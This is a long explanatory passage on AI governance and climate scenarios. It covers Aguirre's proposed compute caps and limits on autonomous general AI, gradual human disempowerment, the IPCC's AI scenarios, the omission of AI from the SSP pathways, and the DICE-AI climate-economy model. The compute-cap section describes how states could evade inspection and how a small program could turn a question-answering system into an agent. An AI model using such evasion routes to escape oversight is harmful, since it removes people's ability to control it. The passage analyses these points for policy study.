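If people keep the option of building AGI later, someone could build it early. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who contributed to the Tool AI Pathway, has proposed rules to prevent this. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), he argues for closing off AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead.

The main rule in *Keep the Future Human* is that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy are too dangerous to build until developers can guarantee that they are secure. A system that lacks one of these properties can be acceptable. In the flooded city, the rule would allow the gate controller, which is narrow, and the question-answering system, which isn't autonomous, but not a highly capable AI manager.

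Aguirre would enforce this partly by limiting computing power. Governments would track how much developers use, and law and hardware would cap it. Suppose the cap for training a model were 10²⁷ operations, about twice the Centre for Future Generations' figure for the largest run of 2024. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the cap would need about 80,000 chips for a year. At a kilowatt each, the chips would use as much electricity as roughly 65,000 American homes, which a company would find hard to hide.

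*Keep the Future Human* suggests that developers use "attested training" for the runs they declare, producing cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used. This proof can't rule out undeclared runs, so inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Tracking new chips is feasible because few factories make the best ones, but tracking the millions that companies have already bought is much harder.

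Autonomy is harder to check than computing power. As the Scientist AI example showed, a short program that needs almost no computing power can turn a system that answers questions into an agent, so inspectors could account for every chip and still miss the program. Aguirre also suggests hardware that limits how fast a model runs, which would give supervisors more time to notice a problem. Another possibility is to prove mathematically that a person can always shut a system down, but *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that such proofs now work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

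### Defection and cheaper computing

A cap can make cheating more rewarding. If everyone else stops at 10²⁷ operations, a country that secretly uses three times as much may take the lead, whereas in an open race it would have to outspend every rival. A government can also hide a data centre more easily than a company can, because it has at least some control over the inspectors, the electricity supply and the newspapers.

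A government's incentive to cheat on an agreement depends on what its leaders expect to gain. Aguirre starts from the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence. Leaders who believe this have little reason to build one, because even the winner of the race would lose control, but leaders who think they could control it have a strong reason to race. An agreement therefore needs inspections that work even when some governments reject Aguirre's view of the danger. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, one of the five that AI World summarises, cooperation holds but enforcement remains fragile.

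Better training methods would weaken the cap even if everyone obeyed it. Suppose that developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability. After five years, a run of 10²⁷ operations would achieve what takes 243 times as much today. To stop capability from rising, governments would have to keep lowering the cap:

| Years from now | Cap needed | Chips needed for one year |
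|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ operations | 80,000 |
| 5 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 330 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 12 |

Inspectors might find 80,000 chips, but they have little chance of finding 12, which would fit in a cupboard. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed. A cap on computing power could slow the discovery of better methods, which often requires large experiments, but it still looks much better suited to gaining ten years than seventy-five.

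Liability would add a financial reason to comply. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A developer could avoid this liability by leaving out one of the three properties. This could work well for ordinary accidents, for the same reason that full liability led the insurance company to keep its reviewer.

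Liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose an AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $100 billion can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. It therefore has reason to spend up to $100 million a year on preventing the disaster, while society would want it to spend up to $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it.

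### Losing influence through small delegations

Even if these limits worked, people could lose influence without anyone building a forbidden system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and people have less power to object by striking or refusing to serve.

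The argument doesn't require an AI with plans of its own, because each replacement can make sense to the people who choose it. A city council might let AI set the pumping schedule, then draft the drainage budget, then answer complaints from residents. If the council handed over a tenth of its remaining decisions each year, no single year's change would look like giving up control, but it would make only 35% of its original decisions after ten years (0.9¹⁰) and 12% after twenty.

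Reversing this may be hard. The engineers who once ran the pumps will have retired, and the companies that supply the AI may have become rich enough to influence the council. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that losses in one area can speed up losses in another, as when economic power becomes political power. The dividend funds in the Tool AI Pathway deal with only part of this problem, because they give people an income without a job but don't restore their ability to threaten to stop working.

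When the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, asked experts about human resilience in a world with AI, their greatest concern was loss of human agency. The centre describes its survey as non-scientific in *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, so it is evidence of what these experts fear, not of how likely it is.

The usual reply is that institutions can reserve decisions for people. A city's charter could require elected councillors to vote on any plan that moves floodwater from one district to another, however good the AI's advice. Machen (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, suggests principles for limiting how AI is used in environmental decisions. They include placing AI within debates among experts and the public, valuing unquantifiable knowledge, and building applications for particular fields.

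Reserving a decision for people achieves little if an AI has already made the important choices. Councillors who vote on three plans have some influence, but an AI that picked those three from 500 may have more. Councillors would need staff who can propose a fourth plan and understand why the AI rejected it. Reservation also depends on a government that continues to respect it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that respect to weaken when the state no longer needs its citizens. Their argument is most convincing if AI can do nearly all work. People keep a good deal of bargaining power while hospitals, armies and tax offices still depend on them.

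### How the IPCC might use AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its sixth assessment took from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and runs to about 8,000 pages. The IPCC already reserves an important decision for its authors and member governments, who agree on the summaries for policymakers. Countries rely on these summaries as a shared account of the science when they negotiate over climate change, so they have to be politically acceptable as well as accurate.

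In *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) describe four ways AI might develop before 2030. The scenarios differ in whether people direct the work or AI automates it, and in whether society accepts or resists AI.

| Scenario | AI and society | Authors' work | Political legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | Automated, accepted | Managing agents and checking their drafts | Human approval may look outdated, and readers may think machines wrote the report |
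| Superior truth machine | Human-directed, accepted | Justifying conclusions that differ from a trusted AI's | Rival groups use AI to produce competing reports |
| Anticipatory resistance | Human-directed, resisted | Assessing a flood of studies largely by hand | Human deliberation is a strength, but limits on AI can look like gatekeeping by rich countries |
| Public backlash | Automated, resisted | Documenting automated steps in teams divided over AI | Any use of AI damages trust, and human approval becomes an asset |

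The time needed for human review is unlikely to force the IPCC to let agents work unchecked. Suppose agents summarised 50,000 studies and an author spent half an hour checking each summary. That would take 25,000 hours, or about 36 hours for each of 700 authors, spread over a cycle of five to seven years. The IPCC also faces much less of the competitive pressure that pushes an insurer to drop its reviewer. Pressure could come instead from readers who get instant answers from their own agents and no longer see why a report should take years.

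In the scenario "Superior truth machine", people direct the AI and make the final judgements, yet they lose authority. The public has come to regard AI summaries as more complete and less biased than human ones. Groups with political aims can feed the same studies to an AI, publish a "shadow" assessment, and claim that the IPCC ignored better work. An author who disagrees with the AI has to explain why, while people trust the AI's version by default. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of loss of influence, and here it happens with AI that fits the tool assumption almost perfectly.

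Governments keep their role in approving the summary in all four scenarios, which supports the reply that institutions can reserve decisions for people. But their approval wouldn't always carry the same weight. It would make the report more credible during a backlash against AI, but might seem slow and old-fashioned if most professionals relied on agents. Delegates could also bring their own AI systems to the negotiations, and if a country depends on Chinese or American technology, that technology might shape its position.

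Banning AI would also have drawbacks. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers who weren't native English speakers needed 91% more time than native speakers to read papers and 51% more to write them. AI translation could help these researchers participate more fully, so a ban intended to protect human judgement might reduce the number of people who can contribute it.

The IPCC can't fully control what happens to a report after publication. Two policymakers who ask a chatbot about melting permafrost may get slightly different answers. Developers can set a model to give more predictable answers, but if it has misread the report, it will repeat the mistake to everyone. An official IPCC chatbot could reduce the number of conflicting interpretations, though it could still make mistakes.

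Buck and colleagues expect the IPCC to end up somewhere between banning AI and requiring it. The IPCC could write criteria for judging AI-assisted assessments and prepare approved material for training AI systems. Or it could do nothing while author teams adopted whatever products publishers and AI companies offered, which would give outside companies influence over the assessment without the IPCC voting for it. This is a real danger because authors can start using chatbots immediately, while a comprehensive AI policy needs the agreement of all the member governments.

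### Capability and governance by 2045

A longer-term scenario has to allow for AI changing the institutions that are supposed to control it. OwnYourAI's *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change* summarises an *AI & Society* article of the same name, which presents four scenarios for 2045. The article examines how global governance as a whole influences and responds to AI and climate policy. The IPCC scenarios mostly take AI's development as given and explore how one institution might cope before 2030.

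Influence in both directions matters more over twenty years than over four. For example, a government might give AI emergency control of its dams after a disastrous flood in 2031. If the system worked well, later governments might leave it in charge and stop training human operators. By 2045 the law could still allow ministers to take back control, but they might have nobody able to run the dams.

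The IPCC scenarios help separate the effects of AI from those of the society using it. Rise of the agents has more automation than Superior truth machine, but public acceptance remains high in both. The main difference is that authors manage agents instead of defending their own conclusions. Anticipatory resistance keeps the work under human direction, as in Superior truth machine, but public acceptance is lower. Authors then have to do more by hand, and human authorship, which had been a weakness, becomes a source of authority.

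The extent of automation depends on governance as well as capability, because the IPCC could decline to automate work that AI was able to do. The Tool AI Pathway also combines the two. How much faster science goes and how much human work the tools can replace depend largely on how capable the tools are. Who receives the income depends on who owns the machines and what the law requires the owners to share. Capability and governance both affect how long the arrangement lasts, since a cap that is easy to enforce in 2027 may be practically impossible to enforce in 2045 if the computing power AI needs keeps falling.

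Long-run scenarios that vary only the date of AGI would therefore leave out much of what matters to the people living in them. Two countries with the same AI in 2045 could have very different poverty rates, and could also differ in whether voters can still change where floodwater is diverted.

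## How climate scenarios to 2100 leave AI out or add it

Climate researchers look at least as far ahead as anyone who writes about AI, but most of their scenarios don't mention it. The scenarios behind the IPCC's reports run to 2100 or later, and governments use them to decide how fast to cut emissions and how high to build sea walls. Leaving AI out of these scenarios can have much the same effect as assuming it will remain a tool, although nobody chose that assumption.

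### From a story to an emissions path

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five accounts of how society may develop to 2100, and each starts with a narrative. Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, summarise how they differ:

| Pathway | Economic growth | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | High in poorer countries, medium in rich ones | Rapid |
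| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Medium, uneven | Medium, uneven |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Slow | Slow |
| SSP4, Inequality | Low in poor countries, medium elsewhere | Rapid in high-tech economies, slow elsewhere |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | High | Rapid |

Researchers then turn each narrative into figures for each country's population, education, urbanization and income. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that researchers updated the population and income figures in 2024. SSP2 now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before, and income per person in 2100 is 10% to 25% lower in most pathways.

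These figures go into an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, energy, land use and emissions. The model estimates how much people will travel, build, heat and eat. It then works out which power stations, vehicles and farms could meet that demand, given their costs and the climate policies in force, and adds up the emissions. Climate models use those emissions to calculate warming.

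One pathway can lead to very different emissions, depending on policy. Hausfather describes seven new scenarios for the next IPCC assessment, four of which start from the same pathway, SSP2. In one of these four, governments keep their 2025 policies and add no more, the world emits 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in 2100, and warming reaches 2.9°C. In another, countries remove far more CO₂ than they emit by 2100, and warming is 1.7°C.

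### Where AI could enter

The Kaya identity is a much simpler way to see what determines emissions:

CO₂ emissions = people × income per person × energy per dollar × CO₂ per unit of energy.

Suppose 10 billion people each earn $30,000 a year in 2100, every dollar of income takes 3 megajoules of energy, and each megajoule releases 50 grams of CO₂. Emissions are then 45 billion tonnes a year.

AI could change all four numbers. It could make people richer, help factories waste less energy and make solar panels cheaper, and even population would change if better medicine let people live longer. Suppose AI raises incomes by 20%, cuts energy per dollar by 10% and cuts CO₂ per unit of energy by 5%. Then emissions change by a factor of

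1.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.026,

so they rise by only 2.6%, although people are much richer. If incomes rose without the savings, emissions would go up by the full 20%. MIT Sloan (2026) gives an estimate of what extra income could do to the climate: if AI eventually raised the world's output by 25%, expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

A model that extends past trends can include AI as one more technology like computers or the internet, but not as a big break from the trend. An economy that grows by 2% a year from 2026 to 2100 ends up 4.3 times as large, compared with 8.9 times at 3%, so a modeller who chooses 2% is making a strong claim about AI.

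The SSPs cover a wide range of economic growth, and SSP5 can partly stand in for a world with very good AI. But each pathway combines a fixed set of assumptions, and SSP5's fast growth comes with heavy use of fossil fuels. None of the five pathways combines fast growth with cheap solar power, or SSP5's growth with SSP4's inequality, though AI might lead to either.

Modellers can also be open about what they leave out. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) asked the teams building the new scenarios to ignore damage from climate change, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage and might otherwise count it twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that their judgement of what is plausible depends on this omission, especially in the scenario with the highest emissions, so readers know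 what to correct for.

Developers of climate scenarios have mostly left out digital technology without saying so. Fan and colleagues found that the SSP narratives don't explicitly mention digitalisation, apart from one reference in SSP5 to global institutions. They found the same omission in the thousands of scenarios that the IPCC reviewed for its 2022 report.

### Three ways to respond

In their 2024 commentary *Chasing artificial intelligence in Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Henrik Carlsen, Björn Nykvist, Somya Joshi and Fredrik Heintz argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete, according to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute. Carlsen, Nykvist and Joshi work at the institute.

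If AI only made solar panels cheaper, modellers could account for it by entering a lower price. But if it changed incomes, education, birth rates and migration to cities all at once, and each of these affected the others, the five narratives might no longer describe the futures most worth planning for. This argument shows that AI could affect every driver, but not by how much, and a 1% change in each wouldn't make any scenario obsolete.

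In *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Rylander (2024) reports three responses that Carlsen sees as possible. One is that researchers stop trying to predict society so far ahead because the uncertainty is too great. That would be honest, but a city still has to choose a height for its sea wall. Without a scenario, its engineers would probably extend past trends themselves, which would bring back the unstated assumption about AI.

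Researchers could instead keep a database of factors and combine them to suit each question. For example, three levels each for AI's capability, independence, adoption and electricity use would give 81 combinations, or 405 when combined with the five SSPs. Nobody would need to run them all, since a grid operator might vary only electricity use and a flood agency might care more about income. Researchers would have to choose whether to assume that AI remains a tool. But they can now compare studies because so many use the same five pathways, and they would lose some of that ability if everyone picked their own combinations.

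Carlsen also suggests letting AI help write the scenarios. He thinks AI may predict its own future better than people predict theirs. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), which brings modelling teams together, has started to organise work on this. IAMC's *Responsible AI for IAM research* lists plans for a database of uses and templates for good practice. AI could produce more narratives than a committee can, but a language model trained on thousands of scenarios that leave AI out may leave it out too.

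### Projecting from 62 countries

Carlsen and Joshi also worked with Fan and colleagues, who tried to add digital technology to the SSPs without rebuilding them. They measured how digital a country is with a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1. It combines telecommunications, education and skills, and online public services. They fitted an equation to data from 62 countries for 2003 to 2020:

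digital level = country constant + a × income per person + b × population + c × research spending.

The country constant allows for lasting differences between countries, such as culture and trust. The fitted value of a means that an extra $10,000 of income per person goes with a rise of about 0.10 in the index. Fan and colleagues checked the equation against data for 2022 and found errors below 3%. They then entered each SSP's income and population figures, estimated research spending from income, and calculated digital levels up to 2050, with rougher projections to 2100.

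The digital level rises in every pathway and is lowest in SSP3 and highest in SSP5. In SSP2, Western Europe reaches North America's 2020 level by 2025, while sub-Saharan Africa passes it only by 2085. The share of people living in countries with a "low" or "very low" digital level in 2050 ranges from 5% in SSP5 to 45% in SSP3. These two categories cover the bottom half of all values projected for 2020 to 2050. The real gap may be wider, because sub-Saharan Africa is represented by two countries, both richer than the region's average. Fan and colleagues extended the method to 180 countries and found about 3.5 billion people in the lower half in SSP3, though they advise caution with that figure.

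An equation fitted to past data tends to include the assumption that AI remains a tool, whatever the researchers using it think about AGI. Between 2003 and 2020, digital technology mostly meant websites, phones and software that people operated. None of the 62 countries had an AGI or large numbers of AI agents, so the equation describes how digital technology spreads when AI is at most a tool. Using it for 2050 assumes that this relationship will last. The successful check against 2022 is little evidence that it will, since ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

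In the equation, higher income makes a country more digital, but becoming more digital can't raise its income, so even very capable AI wouldn't change the economic growth projected in the SSP. Fan and colleagues consider this a more fundamental limitation than uncertainty about future technology. The index may also miss a lot, since a country whose tax office is run by AI agents might score no higher than one whose tax office has a very good website.

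Similar problems arise when researchers use past data to estimate AI's effect on emissions. Fan and colleagues cite a finding that when firms invested 10% more in information technology, emissions were 0.29% lower. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase in investment, emissions would fall by about 7%. But a tenfold increase is far outside what the estimate can support, and spending on office software is a poor guide to spending on AI data centres.

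Fan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They recommend separate what-if scenarios for AI and, citing Carlsen's commentary, accept that a breakthrough to AGI could require an entirely new scenario framework. Their projections still seem useful for the next decade or so, when many countries will be catching up with existing technology. The projections are much weaker evidence about the second half of the century.

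### Asking experts what AI will change

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a 2026 preprint, projects emissions up to 2040 by asking experts about the future instead of relying on the past. The researchers interviewed five experts and held workshops and surveys with twelve others. For each way AI might affect emissions, they took a low, a median and a high value from the experts' answers (the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles). They combined these values into four scenarios and ran them through an integrated assessment model.

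The supplement to *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* lists the inputs. These are some of the values for 2040:

| | AI Flop | AI Race | Climate-misaligned AI | Climate-aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use, as a share of all electricity in 2024 | 3.2% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +5.2% | +55.3% | +11.0% | +5.2% |
| Cost of renewables | −1.7% | −40.2% | −1.7% | −40.2% |
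| Demand for passenger transport | No change | +80.7% | +80.7% | −16.3% |

In the Climate-aligned AI scenario, all of AI's power comes directly from renewables, while in the Climate-misaligned AI scenario, 45% comes directly from fossil fuels and the rest from the grid.

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* reports that total CO₂ emissions up to 2040 range from 11% above to 1.4% below a baseline without AI's effects. At today's rate of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would emit 600 billion tonnes from 2026 to 2040. An extra 11% would be 66 billion tonnes, and a saving of 1.4% would be about 8 billion. The IPCC estimates about 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, so the extra 66 billion would warm the planet by about 0.03°C. That is small, but it counts only fifteen years of emissions, and the effects could grow after 2040.

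The inputs may explain why the range is lopsided. AI raises demand for passenger transport by 80.7% in two of the scenarios but lowers it by only 16.3% in the most favourable one. Cheaper renewables also take time to reduce emissions, because existing power stations can run for decades.

Electricity for AI explains part of the increase. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres, networks and devices used about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4% of the world's electricity. The experts' median estimate for AI alone is 1,395 terawatt-hours in 2030, and their high estimate for 2040 is 8,311. If gas power stations supplied all 8,311, at about 0.4 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 3.3 billion tonnes a year, about 8% of today's emissions. AI would reach that level only at the end of the period. So AI's electricity use couldn't raise total emissions by 11% if the power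 came from gas. The rest would have to come from dirtier power or from what people do with AI, such as travelling further because self-driving cars are cheap.

Another 2026 preprint, *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, supports this. It estimates that the risks to emissions from digital and AI applications in transport and buildings are five times those from data centres and other infrastructure. It also finds that uncertainty about digitalisation, which scenario builders have been leaving out, affects future energy demand and emissions about as much as all the demographic, economic and technological uncertainties that climate pathways include. This is a single preprint, though, and digitalisation covers much more than AI.

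### What the experts assumed AI could do

The experts estimated AI's effects, and the list of model inputs doesn't include its capabilities. The interviewers asked how and when AI might affect efforts to cut emissions, and what the best and worst cases would be in 2050. One expert could have answered with chatbots in mind and another with AGI. For example, renewables could become 40% cheaper because chemists used a program to rank materials, or because AI agents ran the whole laboratory.

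However, the size of the effects looks more like a world of very good AI tools than a world with AGI, though it doesn't rule out AGI. Even the high values describe big improvements in familiar industries rather than an economy that doubles every few years. Economic growth isn't on the list. The closest input is demand for material goods, which is 27.5% higher in 2040 in the median estimate and 86.5% higher in the high one. The high values are only the 80th percentile, so the most extreme answers lie outside the range.

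Even the AI Flop scenario includes a lot of AI, which uses 995 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2040, about as much as all digital infrastructure used in 2023.

The gap between +11% and −1.4% therefore can't show how much difference AGI would make, because nobody varied AGI on its own. DICE-AI, a simpler model of the economy and climate, does distinguish modest from transformative AI.

### The next IPCC assessment

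The seven new scenarios for the next assessment don't appear to represent AI as a cause of social or economic change. Hausfather lists the scenarios' main assumptions as population, technology, economic growth and international cooperation. Van Vuuren and colleagues discuss AI as a way to build emulators, which are fast imitations of climate models. Any effect of AI on society would have to be implicit in the general assumptions about technology and growth.

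AI could still enter the assessment by another route, because the IPCC also reviews scenarios that modelling teams publish independently. IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* encouraged teams to submit theirs by 29 September 2026 for the first draft, but anything published before the IPCC's literature deadline remains eligible. A scenario like AI Race could therefore be included, though submission doesn't guarantee it. (The IPCC also has to decide how to use AI in its own work, as Buck and colleagues discuss, but it could do that without adding AI to any scenario.)

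Leaving AI out may not matter much for the climate models themselves, because a tonne of CO₂ warms the planet by the same amount whether or not AI helped cause it. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that many different societies could produce similar emissions, and they intend other researchers to combine their climate results with other accounts of society. If emissions in a world full of AI agents followed one of the seven paths, the climate results for that path would still apply. They acknowledge that the future may fall outside their range.

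The omission matters more for adaptation, which depends on how rich and well organised people are as well as on how much the planet warms. Van Vuuren and colleagues chose SSP3 for the highest-emission scenario partly because its countries would find it hard to adapt. A coastal city in that scenario faces 3.3°C of warming with little money for a sea wall. If AI had made the city much richer, it could afford the wall at the same level of warming. If the profits from AI had all gone abroad, the city might be no better protected than it is in SSP3.

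## A climate-economy model with modest and transformative AI

Unlike the experts' emission scenarios, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) varies how fast AI makes the economy grow. It adds AI to DICE, an integrated assessment model that William Nordhaus first developed around 1990 and that the United States and other governments have used to estimate the harm from carbon emissions.

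DICE treats the world as a single economy run by an imaginary planner. In every five-year period, the planner divides output between consumption, investment and cuts in emissions, trying to make people as well off as possible over the long run. Emissions warm the planet and warming destroys part of output, so the planner has a reason to pay for cuts. Researchers can also limit the planner's choices. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) uses the low-abatement run to represent current policy. In that run, the average carbon price starts at $6 a tonne and rises by 2.5% a year.

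### How AI enters the equations

Ye and colleagues add a sector that produces AI. Its capital (data centres, for example) was worth about $0.95 trillion in 2020. It loses 10% of its value each year and grows with investment:

next year's AI capital = 0.9 × AI capital + AI investment.

This capital, together with 0.3% of the world's workers, produces AI output. The rest of the economy produces everything else:

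output = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Here A is productivity, K is ordinary capital such as factories and machines, L is labour, and γ, which starts at 0.30, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

AI raises output in two ways. One is faster growth in productivity:

growth of A = usual growth + θ × (extra AI output) × A^(−β).

"Extra" AI output is output beyond the amount already implicit in DICE, and θ sets the strength of its effect. The last term represents ideas becoming harder to find as the economy advances. In the modest case β is 3.1, so an economy twice as productive needs 2^3.1, or 8.6 times, as much extra AI output to get the same boost. In the transformative case β is 2, so the same economy needs only four times as much.

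The other way is automation. As machines take over tasks from workers, γ rises towards a ceiling of 0.34 in the modest case and 0.40 in the transformative one.

Emissions depend on both kinds of capital:

emissions = (1 − m) × (1 − s) × (c × K + c_AI × K_AI).

K_AI is AI capital, and c and c_AI are the emissions per dollar of other capital and AI capital. AI capital emits more per dollar because data centres use so much energy. Ye and colleagues put AI's 2020 emissions at 220 million tonnes, or 0.23 kilograms per dollar of AI capital, and assume that emissions per dollar fall faster for AI than for the rest of the economy until 2050. The variable s is the share of emissions that AI saves, for instance by running factories more efficiently, and is capped at 10%. Climate policy cuts a further share, m.

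Finally, warming of T degrees destroys this share of output:

damage = 0.003467 × T² × [0.58 + 0.42 × (0.95/K_AI)^0.1736].

The bracketed term represents adaptation. Without it, 3°C of warming costs 3.12% of output. The term starts at 1 and shrinks as AI capital grows, but it cannot fall below 0.58. In the low-abatement run it reaches 0.79 in 2050, when AI capital is $51.5 trillion, and 3°C of warming would then cost about 2.5% of output. This achieves half of the possible reduction in damage. Reaching three quarters would take another 54-fold increase in AI capital, to almost $2,800 trillion.

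### Two AI economies in 2100

Modest AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and transformative AI about as much as an industrial revolution. With low abatement, the results for 2100 are:

| | No added AI | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person, before climate damage | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Years for income to double at that rate | 39 | 33 | 17 |
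| Emissions, billion tonnes a year | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

Modest growth stays within the range of the SSPs, while transformative growth is faster than in any of them.

The 4.1% comes from an analogy with three past industrial revolutions. Ye and colleagues calculate that each multiplied growth by between 2.1 and 2.5, and they apply a factor of about 2.3 to DICE's 1.8%. But growth was much slower then. The largest of the three increases was 1.3 percentage points, when world growth rose from 1.2% to 2.5% a year after 1970. Adding that to 1.8%, instead of multiplying, would give 3.1%, and neither method is obviously right.

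The extra emissions come from a larger economy and from computing. In the modest case, the larger economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes a year by 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion. That would bring the total to 84.5 billion, but AI's savings reduce it by about a tenth. In the transformative case, the larger economy adds 21.2 billion and computing adds 40.4 billion, and the savings again reduce the total by about a tenth.

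Ye and colleagues also estimate that the savings would have to reach around 28% in the modest case and 90% in the transformative one to cancel both sources. The 90% figure looks high, since halving emissions would be enough based on the numbers for 2100 alone, but both figures are far above the model's limit of 10%.

### Why adaptation does less for transformative AI

To compare losses in different years, Ye and colleagues convert them into a permanent cut in consumption. They measure the loss against an ideal world that gets AI's benefits without its extra warming, and express it as a percentage of consumption in a world without added AI.

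| Permanent consumption loss | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement, no AI adaptation | 2.73% | 25.73% |
| Low abatement, AI adaptation | 1.59% | 23.24% |
| Optimal carbon tax, no AI adaptation | 0.58% | 2.47% |
| Optimal carbon tax, AI adaptation | 0.28% | 0.99% |

With low abatement, adaptation reduces the loss by about 42% in the modest case (1.14/2.73) but only 10% in the transformative one (2.49/25.73). It saves more consumption in the transformative case, but this is a small share of a much larger loss.

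To see why, suppose that by 2100 adaptation prevents 30% of damage in both cases, a round number between the 21% in 2050 and the maximum of 42%.

| | No added AI | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage before adaptation, share of output | 4.0% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Damage after adaptation | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Modest AI adds little warming, and the adaptation it enables reduces damage from all warming, including warming that would have happened anyway, so total damage is lower than it would be without AI. Transformative AI adds 0.8°C, and because damage rises with the square of the temperature, adaptation doesn't quite offset the extra damage. The gap widens after 2100, when warming in the transformative case eventually reaches 6.9°C.

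The snapshot doesn't reproduce the 42% and 10%, which cover all future years and include the effects of damage on investment. The losses also look too large to come only from AI's warming, since an extra 0.1°C in 2100 reduces output by about a quarter of a percent. Ye and colleagues take the temperatures for their ideal world from DICE. If they used its run with an optimal carbon tax, the low-abatement losses would also include some of the losses from weak climate policy, which would have occurred even without AI.

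In the baseline results, people are still better off with AI. Before the climate loss, modest AI is worth a permanent 7.6% rise in consumption, and transformative AI is worth an 87% rise. Warming takes away about a fifth of the gain from modest AI and a quarter of the gain from transformative AI.

### What a carbon tax changes

The optimal carbon tax is the one that makes people best off over the long run, counting both the damage it prevents and what it costs. Even without adaptation, it reduces the climate loss by 79% in the modest case and 90% in the transformative case. In the transformative case, where growth is fast, that reduction is nine times as large as the one from adaptation alone.

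Combining the tax with adaptation reduces losses more than their separate effects suggest. In the transformative case, the model gives a loss of 2.47% with the tax alone and 0.99% with both. Adaptation alone cuts losses by a tenth, so if the two effects multiplied, the loss with both would be about 2.2%.

Under an optimal tax, temperatures rise by 2.8°C by 2100 in the modest case and 3.3°C in the transformative one, even though emissions in the transformative case have fallen to zero by then. Climate costs, including the cost of cutting emissions, offset 1% of the benefits of transformative AI under the optimal tax, about 3% under a strict 2°C limit, and 27% with low abatement.

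In DICE-AI, climate policy increases investment in transformative AI, even though AI adds to emissions. The planner invests 5.1% of output in transformative AI in 2100 with low abatement, and 12.7% with a 2°C limit. Climate damage destroys part of the output that AI helps produce, so preventing the damage makes AI a better investment.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the consumption that people lose, now and later, because of one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. With low abatement and AI adaptation, DICE-AI gives these values per tonne, in 2019 dollars:

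| | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added AI | $84 | $166 | $492 |
| Modest AI | $61 | $126 | $376 |
| Transformative AI | $105 | $396 | $4,239 |

(The paper's text gives $425 and $4,107 for transformative AI in 2050 and 2100, but its table of results lists those values under "no adaptation".)

Modest AI lowers the social cost because adaptation makes each tonne less harmful. When Ye and colleagues switch adaptation off, the figure for 2050 is $171, slightly above the value without AI. Transformative AI makes the social cost nearly nine times as high in 2100, partly because warming destroys a share of output and output is far larger. The increase therefore doesn't mean nine times as much hardship.

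Fast growth can also make a tonne emitted today seem less important. Under the optimal tax, the social cost in 2025 is $69 without added AI but only $36 with transformative AI. DICE-AI gives a dollar less weight when the person who loses it is rich, and it discounts future losses at roughly

1.1% + 1.35 × growth in consumption per person.

Growth of 1.8% gives a discount rate of about 3.5% a year, so a loss of $1,000 in fifty years counts as $180 today. Growth of 4.1% gives a discount rate of 6.6%, and the same loss counts as $40. With low abatement, the extra damage outweighs the heavier discounting.

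All of these numbers are uncertain even without AI. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) gives a mean of $185 a tonne, with a 5% to 95% range of $44 to $413.

### Modest growth and no AGI are different assumptions

DICE-AI has no variable for how general AI is or whether it acts by itself, so someone who believes that AI will remain a tool needs a separate argument for using only the modest case.

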